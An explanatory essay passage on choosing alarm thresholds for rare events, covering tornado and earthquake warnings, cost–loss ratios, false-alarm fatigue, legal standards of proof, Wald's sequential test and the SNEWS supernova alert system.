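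The argument about rare weather is much older than Matthews's calculation. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, describe the tornado predictions that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army published in 1884. Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or over 96%, but critics soon pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2%. Finley predicted 100 tornadoes, about twice as many as occurred, and 28 of those predictions were correct. Acting on them would therefore have been better than ignoring them if missing a tornado was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm. As Murphy observed, people generally consider misses the worse mistake, so forecasters predict rare and severe events more often than they happen, as Finley did.

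Ebert and Milne recommend judging the skill of such forecasts by the hit rate minus the false positive rate, which is the Youden index again. A forecaster who sets the alarm level to maximize it is acting as if K were 1. With 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, that means treating a missed tornado as 54 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio might be reasonable for tornadoes, but it is calculated from how rare they are, without considering the damage they do.

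### Should a city act on an earthquake prediction?

Matthews applied the same reasoning to earthquakes in 1997 and returns to it in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (2025). The chance that a major earthquake will strike a particular city in any given week is far below 1%. Even if some warning sign preceded every major earthquake, most alerts would be false unless the sign's false positive rate was lower still. Matthews concludes that predicting earthquakes in time to evacuate a city was never realistic.

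Requiring most alerts to be genuine sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if a missed earthquake and a needless evacuation are equally bad. Suppose a city has one major earthquake a century, or one in about 5,200 weeks, and a sign that always precedes it also appears in 1% of other weeks. There would be about 52 false alarms for each true one. Suppose also that evacuating a million people for a week costs $500 per person, and that a timely evacuation would save 100,000 lives. The false alarms would cost $26 billion a century, or $260,000 for each life saved, which is far less than rich countries often spend to prevent a death. With these invented figures, the city should evacuate at every alert, even though 98% of them are false.

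The example assumes an extraordinarily good warning sign, a very deadly earthquake and an orderly evacuation. The seismologist Robert Geller, in an article published by the Seismological Society of America (1997), thought acting on a prediction would be so expensive that the prediction should have about a 50% chance of being right. In the forecasters' terms, this means that acting would cost about half of what it would save.

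Researchers haven't found a warning sign that would meet either standard. Officials evacuated the Chinese city of Haicheng in February 1975, the day before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake, and only about 2,000 of its more than one million people died. But Matthews recounts that the decision to evacuate owed much to gut feeling and luck and followed several false alarms. The following year, an earthquake at Tangshan had no foreshocks to alert officials and killed at least 240,000 people.

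A city can also take cheaper precautions. *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Woo, 2017) proposes choosing among them by comparing the probability of an earthquake with each action's leverage. Leverage is the loss the action would prevent divided by its cost, which is the inverse of the cost–loss ratio. If the chance of an earthquake this week rises to one in a thousand, any action with a leverage above 1,000 is worth taking.

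Stopping a train is one such action. The fastest waves from an earthquake arrive before the most destructive ones, and Japan's bullet trains have used them as an alarm since the 1960s. A false alarm delays some passengers, while a missed earthquake could derail a train at full speed. Strong building codes are a precaution that needs no alarm. Matthews contrasts the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, which killed fewer than 600 people, with a far weaker one in Haiti a few weeks earlier that killed well over 100,000.

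### Costs that vary from person to person

A false positive in prostate cancer screening can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and a false negative can lead to death. Patients differ in how they compare these harms, so no single threshold is right for all of them. Flores and colleagues point out that judging a test by its accuracy amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where over half of the papers used it.

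A doctor can ask each patient how bad each mistake would be for them, but a siren serves a whole town, where the costs differ from person to person. One approach is to add up everyone's costs and set the siren's trigger level to minimize the total. This favors people with expensive property, unless somebody weights their losses differently. Another approach is to issue several grades of warning. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* proposes a method that allows any number of grades, with separate sets of costs for the general public and for particular users. According to the paper, most existing warning systems have no formally defined rule of this kind.

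### Costs known only within a range

Suppose the operator knows only that a day's service is worth between $50,000 and $500,000, with every value equally likely. If the operator still won't know the exact value when the alarm sounds, they can use the average, $275,000, provided the alarm gives no information about the value. Acting on the first detector's alarms is then the right choice, because this stops being worthwhile only if each false alarm costs more than about $475,000.

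It's different if the operator has to buy a detector now but will know each day's value before deciding what to do. Only the cheaper detector lets the operator adjust the alarm level to the day's value. The table shows the lowest possible cost over 100,000 days with each detector.

| Value of a day's service | First detector | Cheaper detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | $150 million | $272 million |
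| $100,000 | $250 million | $349 million |
| $200,000 | $450 million | $433 million |
| $500,000 | $1,000 million | $548 million |
| Average over the whole range | $598 million | $455 million |

An operator who compared the detectors only at $100,000 would buy the first one. But the cheaper one is the better choice over the whole range because it remains useful when service is valuable.

Flores and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging for classifiers. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. It also equals the average cost of the resulting decisions if every cost–loss ratio from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that this gives weight to ratios no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and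 colleagues accept the objection, so they propose a version that averages only over a realistic range, such as 5% to 20%. Someone still has to choose the range, but a range is easier to defend than a single number.

### Losses too large to average

*Predictability and economic value* assumes that people care only about how much money they lose on average. This is reasonable for a company with hundreds of satellites, but less so for an operator with $12 million in total, who would lose almost all of it in a missed storm.

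One way to allow for this is to treat equal percentage losses as equally bad, so that going from $12 million to $6 million hurts as much as going from $6 million to $3 million. The operator with $12 million should then switch off whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.45%, instead of 0.99%. For an operator with $100 million, the threshold is 0.94%, so the adjustment hardly matters. (These figures consider one day's decision at a time.)

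Insurers and governments also worry about the largest total losses over many years. Stephenson (2025) studies how much forecasts reduce these losses in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. In a decade so bad that only one in 20 is worse, a satellite operator who never switches off loses $70 million. Following the detector reduces this to about $18 million. This saving of roughly three-quarters is about the same as in an average decade.

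The calculation becomes much less trustworthy when a tiny probability multiplies an enormous loss. Suppose an engineer suggests that an extreme storm could leave the satellite out of control and start a chain of collisions in orbit, causing $10 trillion of damage, and that switching off would prevent this. If the chance is one in ten million on a given day, the expected loss is $1 million a day, and the operator should switch off permanently, whatever the detector shows. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is $10,000 a day, and the operator should ignore the suggestion on days without an alarm.

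The operator could not use the storm records to tell which of the two estimates is right. It would take about 82,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate of one in ten million days with 95% confidence. The decision therefore depends entirely on the number the operator knows least about. The calculation also leaves out comparable dangers of switching off. A satellite that failed to restart could cause collisions too, and if switching off carried the same one-in-ten-million risk, the two risks would cancel out.

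A small probability of disaster can still matter. Kaplow notes that it may be right to refuse a nuclear power plant a license because of one. But engineers have some basis for estimating that probability, because they can study how a reactor might fail. The satellite operator would likewise do better to have someone study the physics of collisions, or to look for a cheap precaution that is worth taking under either estimate.

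### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next one. If so, its cost depends on how often alarms are false, and therefore on the policy itself.

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add disobedience to the cost–loss model. If only a share q of people obey warnings, issuing one when the forecast probability is p changes the average cost by q × (C − p·L). This is a saving whenever p is above C/L, whatever the share q, so the best threshold is still C/L. Disobedience makes warnings less valuable, but it isn't by itself a reason to issue fewer of them.

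The threshold should change if false alarms reduce q. Suppose, as Roulston and Smith do, that forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Suppose also that protection costs a tenth of the loss, and that the share of people who obey equals the share of warnings that come true. This last assumption is invented and is harsh on the forecaster. With a threshold of 10%, 45% of warnings are false and 55% of people obey. The best threshold is about 37%, because withholding low-probability warnings makes people more likely to obey the rest. More than two-thirds then obey, and total savings are 13% higher than with the 10% threshold.

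Studies disagree about how large the effect is. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They controlled for other influences, but the areas may have differed in ways their statistical model missed.

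The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn ran an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and varied how often each group's advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly didn't significantly change how often people followed the advice. When the forecast included a probability, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 that threatened their coast but came ashore in North Carolina. For most residents, the earlier false alarm wasn't an important factor in deciding whether to leave.

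People may also ignore an alarm for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. In February 2005, a mistaken emergency broadcast called for the evacuation of all of Connecticut. Residents stayed put, and most commonly changed the channel or looked for confirmation elsewhere.

The evidence suggests that a forecaster shouldn't assume a large cry-wolf effect, or rule one out. For the satellite, the cost of the effect is easy to estimate once somebody has measured how the staff respond to false alarms. Each alarm they obey saves about $358,000 on average, counting true and false alarms together. If one false alarm makes them 10 percentage points more likely to ignore the next alarm, it costs about $36,000 in addition to the $100,000 of lost service. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a similar penalty for lost trust in its estimates of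 what forecasts are worth. It also allows for losses that make each other worse, and its results are highly sensitive to the assumptions about those losses.

### When the threshold changes how often the event happens

The amount of evidence needed to punish people may affect how often crimes, frauds and accidents happen, because people who know that amount can change what they do. An operator's alarm setting has no such effect on storms. Kaplow shows that this change in behavior alters the rule for when to act.

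If a regulator only decides what may happen in future, such as whether to approve a merger, Kaplow's rule is the familiar one of prohibiting the act if the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds K. A court that fines people for past acts can't undo the harm, so the benefit of its fines comes from *deterrence*, the harmful acts that people don't commit because they expect to be fined. The cost is *chilling*, the harmless or useful acts that people avoid for fear of a mistaken fine.

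Suppose that the court considers accepting slightly weaker evidence. Harmful acts will lead to a fine a little more often, and so will harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of the newly accepted evidence determines how the two increases compare. The change is worth making if

likelihood ratio > (acts chilled × loss per chilled act) / (acts deterred × gain per deterred act)

where both numbers of acts are for the same small increase in the chance of a fine. The base rate has dropped out. What matters now is how many people would change their behavior, not how many of the acts that reach the court are harmful.

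For example, suppose nine in ten acts that reach a court are harmless. Preventing a harmful act gains $50,000, and preventing a harmless one loses $4,000. If the chance of a fine rises by one percentage point, people commit 2 fewer harmful acts and 10 fewer harmless ones.

| Rule | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- |
| Fine if the act is more likely harmful than not | 9 |
| Minimize expected cost, with behavior fixed | 0.72 |
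| Minimize expected cost, with deterrence and chilling | 0.4 |

Ordinary civil courts use the first of these rules, the *preponderance of the evidence*, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. In this example, that rule demands far too much evidence. But if fines deterred so few people that the same increase prevented only 0.1 harmful acts, the last figure would rise from 0.4 to 8.

A court that aims for a fixed posterior probability may also be unable to reach it simply by demanding stronger evidence. A stricter standard gives people less reason to avoid harmless acts that might look suspicious, so more of those acts come before the court. Kaplow points out that the acts just above the new standard could then be less likely to be harmful than those just above the old one.

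The same could happen with the polygraph. The National Research Council's example treated the number of spies as fixed, at 10 among 10,000 employees. A stricter test might discourage some spies from applying, but it might also drive away loyal people who don't want to risk their careers on it. An agency that set its alarm level from the old figures would need to update them after the change and include the good employees it never hired among the costs.

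## Should you act at once or take another reading first?

So far the operator has had to act on the reading or ignore it. Often the operator can also take a second reading. This can prevent a needless shutdown, but the storm may arrive while the operator is waiting.

### How much do repeated readings add?

If the errors in different readings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Each yes from the cartoon's detector multiplies the odds of an explosion by 35, and each no divides them by 35. Starting from the invented base rate of one in a million, a run of yeses has this effect:

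| Yeses in a row | Odds that the sun has exploded | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 28,571 | 0.0035% |
| 2 | 1 to 816 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 1 to 23 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 52 to 1 | 98% |

After four yeses, the Bayesian should stop offering the bet.

The answers are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the sun had exploded, one answer would not help predict the next. This is true if the detector rolls new dice each time. If it rolled them once a night and reused the result, every answer would match the first, and a hundred yeses would leave the odds at 1 to 28,571.

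Real instruments are often somewhere in between. Suppose a fault in the first storm detector makes every reading an alarm on 0.5% of quiet days, while its other false alarms are independent and its overall false alarm rate is still 2%. Two alarms in a row then mean a 15% chance of a storm, compared with 69% if all the errors were independent. More alarms can't raise the chance above 17%, because the fault gives any run of alarms at least a 0.5% probability on a quiet day, which limits the likelihood ratio to 200. The operator would learn more from a different kind of detector, which is unlikely to have the same fault.

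*Reconciling Binary Replicates* (Royer-Carenzi, Lorenzo and Pudlo, 2025) cites earlier work showing that people who ignore this kind of correlation trust their estimates too much. It also criticizes the common practice of averaging repeated yes-or-no readings. If the errors are independent, two alarms and two silences mean only a 0.6% chance of a storm, even though they average 50%. Three alarms and one silence mean an 85% chance.

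### What is a second reading worth?

After one alarm, the chance of a storm is 4.5%, and switching off costs $95,000 on average. Suppose the operator takes an independent second reading and does whatever it indicates. A second alarm raises the chance of a storm to 69%, and a silence lowers it to 0.24%, which is below the break-even probability of 0.99%. If the delay is harmless, the average cost is

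4.5% × 5% × $10 million + 95.5% × 2% × $100,000 ≈ $25,000

The first term covers storms that the second reading misses, and the second term covers repeated false alarms. The second reading therefore saves about $71,000, which is the most the operator should pay for it.

Suppose a share w of storms strikes before the second reading is ready. The average cost of waiting then rises by about $431,000 × w, so waiting costs more than acting at once when w exceeds about 16%. The totals over 100,000 days are as follows.

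| Policy | Storm days left on | Quiet days switched off | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off at the first alarm | 5 | 1,998 | $250 million |
| Check first, delay harmless | 10 | 40 | $102 million |
| Check first, 10% of storms strike during the wait | 19 | 40 | $192 million |
| Check first, 20% strike during the wait | 28 | 40 | $282 million |

Even if the delay does no harm, requiring a second reading nearly doubles the number of missed storms, because the detector has to detect each storm twice. The second reading is still worthwhile because it eliminates 98% of the false alarms. If the detector has the all-day fault described above, checking with the same detector costs about $48,000 per alarm instead of $25,000, so the longest delay worth accepting is shorter.

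Another reading is worth taking only if one of its possible results would change the decision. After one silence, an alarm would raise the chance of a storm to only 0.24%, so the operator would still leave the satellite on. After two alarms, a silence would lower the chance only to 10%, so the operator would still switch it off.

### Do nothing, check or act

When you can check before acting, two thresholds replace the single break-even probability. Pauker and Kassirer, who had derived the treatment threshold in 1975, worked out both in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the probability of disease is below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result. Both thresholds depend on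 the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

Royer-Carenzi and colleagues derive a general version for a classifier that may answer yes, no or "inconclusive". Suppose that an inconclusive answer costs a if there is no event and d if there is one. It is the cheapest answer when the probability of the event is between

a / (a + C_FN − d) and (C_FP − a) / (C_FP − a + d)

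For the satellite, "inconclusive" means taking one more reading and following it. If the delay is harmless, a is 2% of $100,000, or $2,000, and d is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. The thresholds are then 0.021% and 16.4%. These match the earlier limits of one day in 4,751 and about one in six, between which the detector was worth following at all.

After one alarm, the chance of a storm is 4.5%, which is between the thresholds, so the operator should take another reading. If 10% of storms strike during the wait, d rises and the upper threshold falls to 6.3%, so the operator should still take another reading. If 20% do, the upper threshold falls to 3.9%, and the operator should switch off at once. Charging a fee for each reading brings the thresholds closer together. They meet at 0.99% when the fee is about $92,000, and at any higher fee another reading is never worthwhile.

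Royer-Carenzi and colleagues tried their methods on data from 50 dental patients, who had between one and six readings each. The readings missed 34% of infections and gave false positives 19% of the time. A wrong answer counted as a loss of 1 and an inconclusive one as 0.45. Their Bayesian method had a total loss of 10.2, against 11.7 for averaging. A closely related method that used only the single best estimate of the error rates had a loss of 11.9. It differed from the Bayesian method on three patients, all healthy, whom it classified as infected and the Bayesian method classified as inconclusive. But with a deliberately bad prior, the Bayesian method's loss rose to 18.9, the highest of any method.

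The usual calculation can also make testing look less valuable than it is. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds assume a fixed hit rate and false positive rate, while many tests give a graded result whose best cut-off depends on the probability of disease beforehand. If the operator checks the first detector's alarm with the cheaper detector and leaves its alarm level at 2.27, checking costs about $107,000 on average, which is more than switching off immediately. But that level was chosen for days when the chance of a storm was 0.1%. When the chance is 4.5%, the best level is 0.98, and checking costs only about $25,000.

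### The Navy captain's doubt

After an alarm and a silence, the chance of a storm is 0.24%, which is still between the two thresholds for a free and harmless reading. The operator should therefore take a third reading, and perhaps more, so the problem becomes deciding when to stop taking readings.

QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* describes how this problem arose in the Second World War. The US Navy had told a captain to compare two designs of an ordnance device by firing test rounds, using a rule with a fixed sample size. The captain doubted the rule and took the problem to Milton Friedman, then in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wald, also in the group, soon solved it.

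Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* updates the likelihood ratio after every reading. The investigator first chooses a hit rate h and a false positive rate f for the whole procedure, then

- acts if the likelihood ratio reaches h/f,
- decides against acting if it falls to m/(1 − f), and
- takes another reading if it is in between.

The upper limit works because every sequence of readings that ends there is at least h/f times as probable with the event as without it. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit. The error rates are usually approximate because the last reading can take the ratio past a limit rather than exactly to it.

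For the cartoon's detector the limits can be exact, because a yes and a no cancel. If we set them at 35² and 1/35², the test stops when one answer is two ahead of the other. Wald's test then takes 2.1 readings on average and gives the wrong answer once in 1,226 uses, while taking three readings and going with the majority is wrong about once in 440. These figures don't depend on the base rate, but the choice of limits does. If the chance of an explosion is one in a million, someone betting at even money should wait until the yeses are four ahead.

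Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that Wald's test needs the fewest readings on average of any test with the same two error rates, whether or not the event has happened. The following year, Arrow and colleagues showed how to find the stopping rule with the lowest expected loss by working backwards from the last possible reading.

### Is the saving due to Bayes or to stopping early?

QuantEcon simulated the captain's problem to measure how much the doubt mattered. A decision maker draws numbers between 0 and 1 and has to decide which of two distributions they come from. One is uniform, and the other, a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1.2, favors high numbers. The two are equally likely at the start, either mistake costs 100, and each draw costs 1.25.

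| | Fixed sample, called frequentist | Sequential, called Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it stops | After 8 numbers | When the probability of the even distribution is at most 5.0% or at least 94.5% |
| Average numbers drawn | 8 | 7.54 |
| Average cost of drawing | 10.00 | 9.43 |
| Average cost of mistakes | 8.33 | 2.84 |
| Total | 18.33 | 12.27 |

(A separate calculation put the sequential total at 11.36, but it relied on only 1,000 random numbers from each distribution. The 12.27 comes from the same simulated samples as the fixed rule's total.)

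The sequential rule draws almost as many numbers, so most of its advantage comes from making fewer mistakes, about 3% instead of 8%. It stops early when the evidence is clear and uses the draws it saves for difficult cases. It averages about 6 draws when the even distribution is true and about 9 when the other is.

The whole difference in the table comes from permission to stop early, so the labels "frequentist" and "Bayesian" are misleading here. QuantEcon chose the fixed rule's sample size and cut-off to minimize expected loss under the same prior and costs as the sequential rule. As QuantEcon acknowledges in the lecture, this makes it a Bayes rule with a sample size fixed in advance. A Bayesian who had to order all the test rounds beforehand would also choose 8 and have an expected loss of 18.33, and a frequentist could use Wald's test to stop early.

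That difference depends on the prior, ranging from 2.63 to 8.62 for priors between 10% and 90%. Near the ends of that range, part of the difference is an artifact of the simulation's limits, because deciding without drawing any numbers would be better than using any fixed sample the simulation allowed.

The two schools still differ on how to treat the stopping rule. If someone consults the cartoon's detector up to ten times a night and stops at the first yes, they will get a yes on about 25% of nights without an explosion, even though each answer has only a 1 in 36 chance of being wrong. A frequentist therefore has to know the stopping rule before calculating the false positive rate. A Bayesian needs only the answers, including the noes. If the first yes comes after three noes, the four answers together are evidence against an explosion, whatever the person had planned to do next.

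Wald's limits also bound the false-alarm rate for a frequentist who keeps taking readings. On quiet days, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many readings you take.

### The Supernova Early Warning System

Physicists use neutrino detectors to find out whether a star has exploded. When the core of a massive star collapses, neutrinos escape almost immediately, but the first light escapes only when a shock wave reaches the surface. According to *Supernova Detection at SNOLAB* (Caden, Sekula and Yen, 2024), that takes from 30 minutes to 10 hours. A neutrino alarm could therefore give astronomers time to watch the explosion from the start.

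A single neutrino detector has false alarms from causes such as electronic noise and light sensors that flash. Habig estimates in *of Exploding Stars, Weakly-Interacting Particles, and Being Prepared* that a person can rule most of them out in about an hour, but that may be the neutrinos' entire head start over the supernova's light. The Supernova Early Warning System (SNEWS) gets its second reading from another detector instead. If at least two detectors report a burst within ten seconds, its computer can send an alert without waiting for a human.

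In *SNEWS*, Antonioli, Fienberg and colleagues set the acceptable rate of false alerts at one per century and let each detector raise at most one false alarm a week. Two detectors at that limit would coincide by chance about once in 580 years. Four detectors make six pairs, so a chance coincidence between any two would happen about once in 97 years. With more detectors, either each needs a lower false alarm rate or the system has to require alarms from three at once. Caden and colleagues estimate that three of five detectors would coincide by accident once in a few million years.

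The share of alerts that would be real depends on how often stars explode in our galaxy. Antonioli and colleagues used a typical estimate of one every 30 years. *SNEWS 2.0* (Al Kharusi, BenZvi and colleagues, 2020) uses a newer estimate of 1.63 ± 0.46 per century. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) extrapolates from massive stars near the sun and gets only 0.4 to 0.5 per century. If the system catches every supernova and sends one false alert per century, these rates give the following shares.

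| Estimate used by | Supernovae per century | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antonioli and colleagues | about 3.3 | 77% |
| Al Kharusi and colleagues | 1.17 to 2.09 | 54% to 68% |
| *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* | 0.4 to 0.5 | 29% to 33% |

At 1.63 supernovae per century, 62% of alerts would be real, about the same as after four yeses from the cartoon's detector. With a single detector that gives a false alarm every week, only about one in 3,200 alarms would be real. The shares in the table are for the highest permitted rate of false alerts, so the true ones could be higher.

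An alert from three detectors would almost certainly not be a chance coincidence, even with the lowest supernova rate, but a shared cause could still produce a false alert. Antonioli and colleagues considered electrical noise and earthquakes, which could affect neighboring detectors, and solar flares, which could in principle affect distant ones, though they thought this very unlikely. They were more concerned about hackers sending a fake alert. If something like that happened even once in a thousand years, it would be thousands of times as common as an accidental triple coincidence.

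Requiring agreement could also cause the system to miss a real supernova. *Observing the Next Galactic Supernova* (2013) points out that outsiders couldn't calculate this risk, because the participating teams had agreed to keep their detectors' false alarm rates and running times secret.

One false alert per century is a very strict limit if only telescope time is at stake. Suppose that missing the first light of a supernova is 100 times as bad as wasting a night's observing. Astronomers should then respond to any alert that is more than about 1% likely to be real. With 1.63 supernovae per century, they could tolerate about 163 false alerts per century. But the founders also had to protect the system's reputation. Kara, Torres-Lara and colleagues (2024), in *The SNEWS 2.0 Alert Software for the Coincident Detection of Neutrinos*, write that a single false alarm "would have been the death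 of the project" at the start. They think astronomers now accept false alarms if each alert comes with a confidence level, so that recipients can decide how to respond.

The original system has something like an inconclusive verdict. It sends a "gold" alert automatically, within about five minutes by the original estimate. If the detectors' signals coincide but the data don't meet the quality criteria, it sends a "silver" alert to the experimenters only, who check it before telling anyone else. Antonioli and colleagues expected this check to take 20 minutes or more. The replacement, SNEWS 2.0, is closer to a sequential test. Its software sends an alert when two detectors agree and updates it whenever another detector joins or one withdraws its report. Habig describes plans for several alert thresholds that each recipient could choose from.

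The original system has run automatically since July 2005, and SNEWS plans to keep it running until version 2.0 launches. *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) describes SNEWS as the primary channel for alerts about supernovae in our galaxy. Kara and colleagues write that its mailing list has nearly 7,000 subscribers but has never had a coincidence to report. That isn't surprising, because with 1.63 supernovae and one false alert expected per century, the chance of 21 years without an alert is about 58%.
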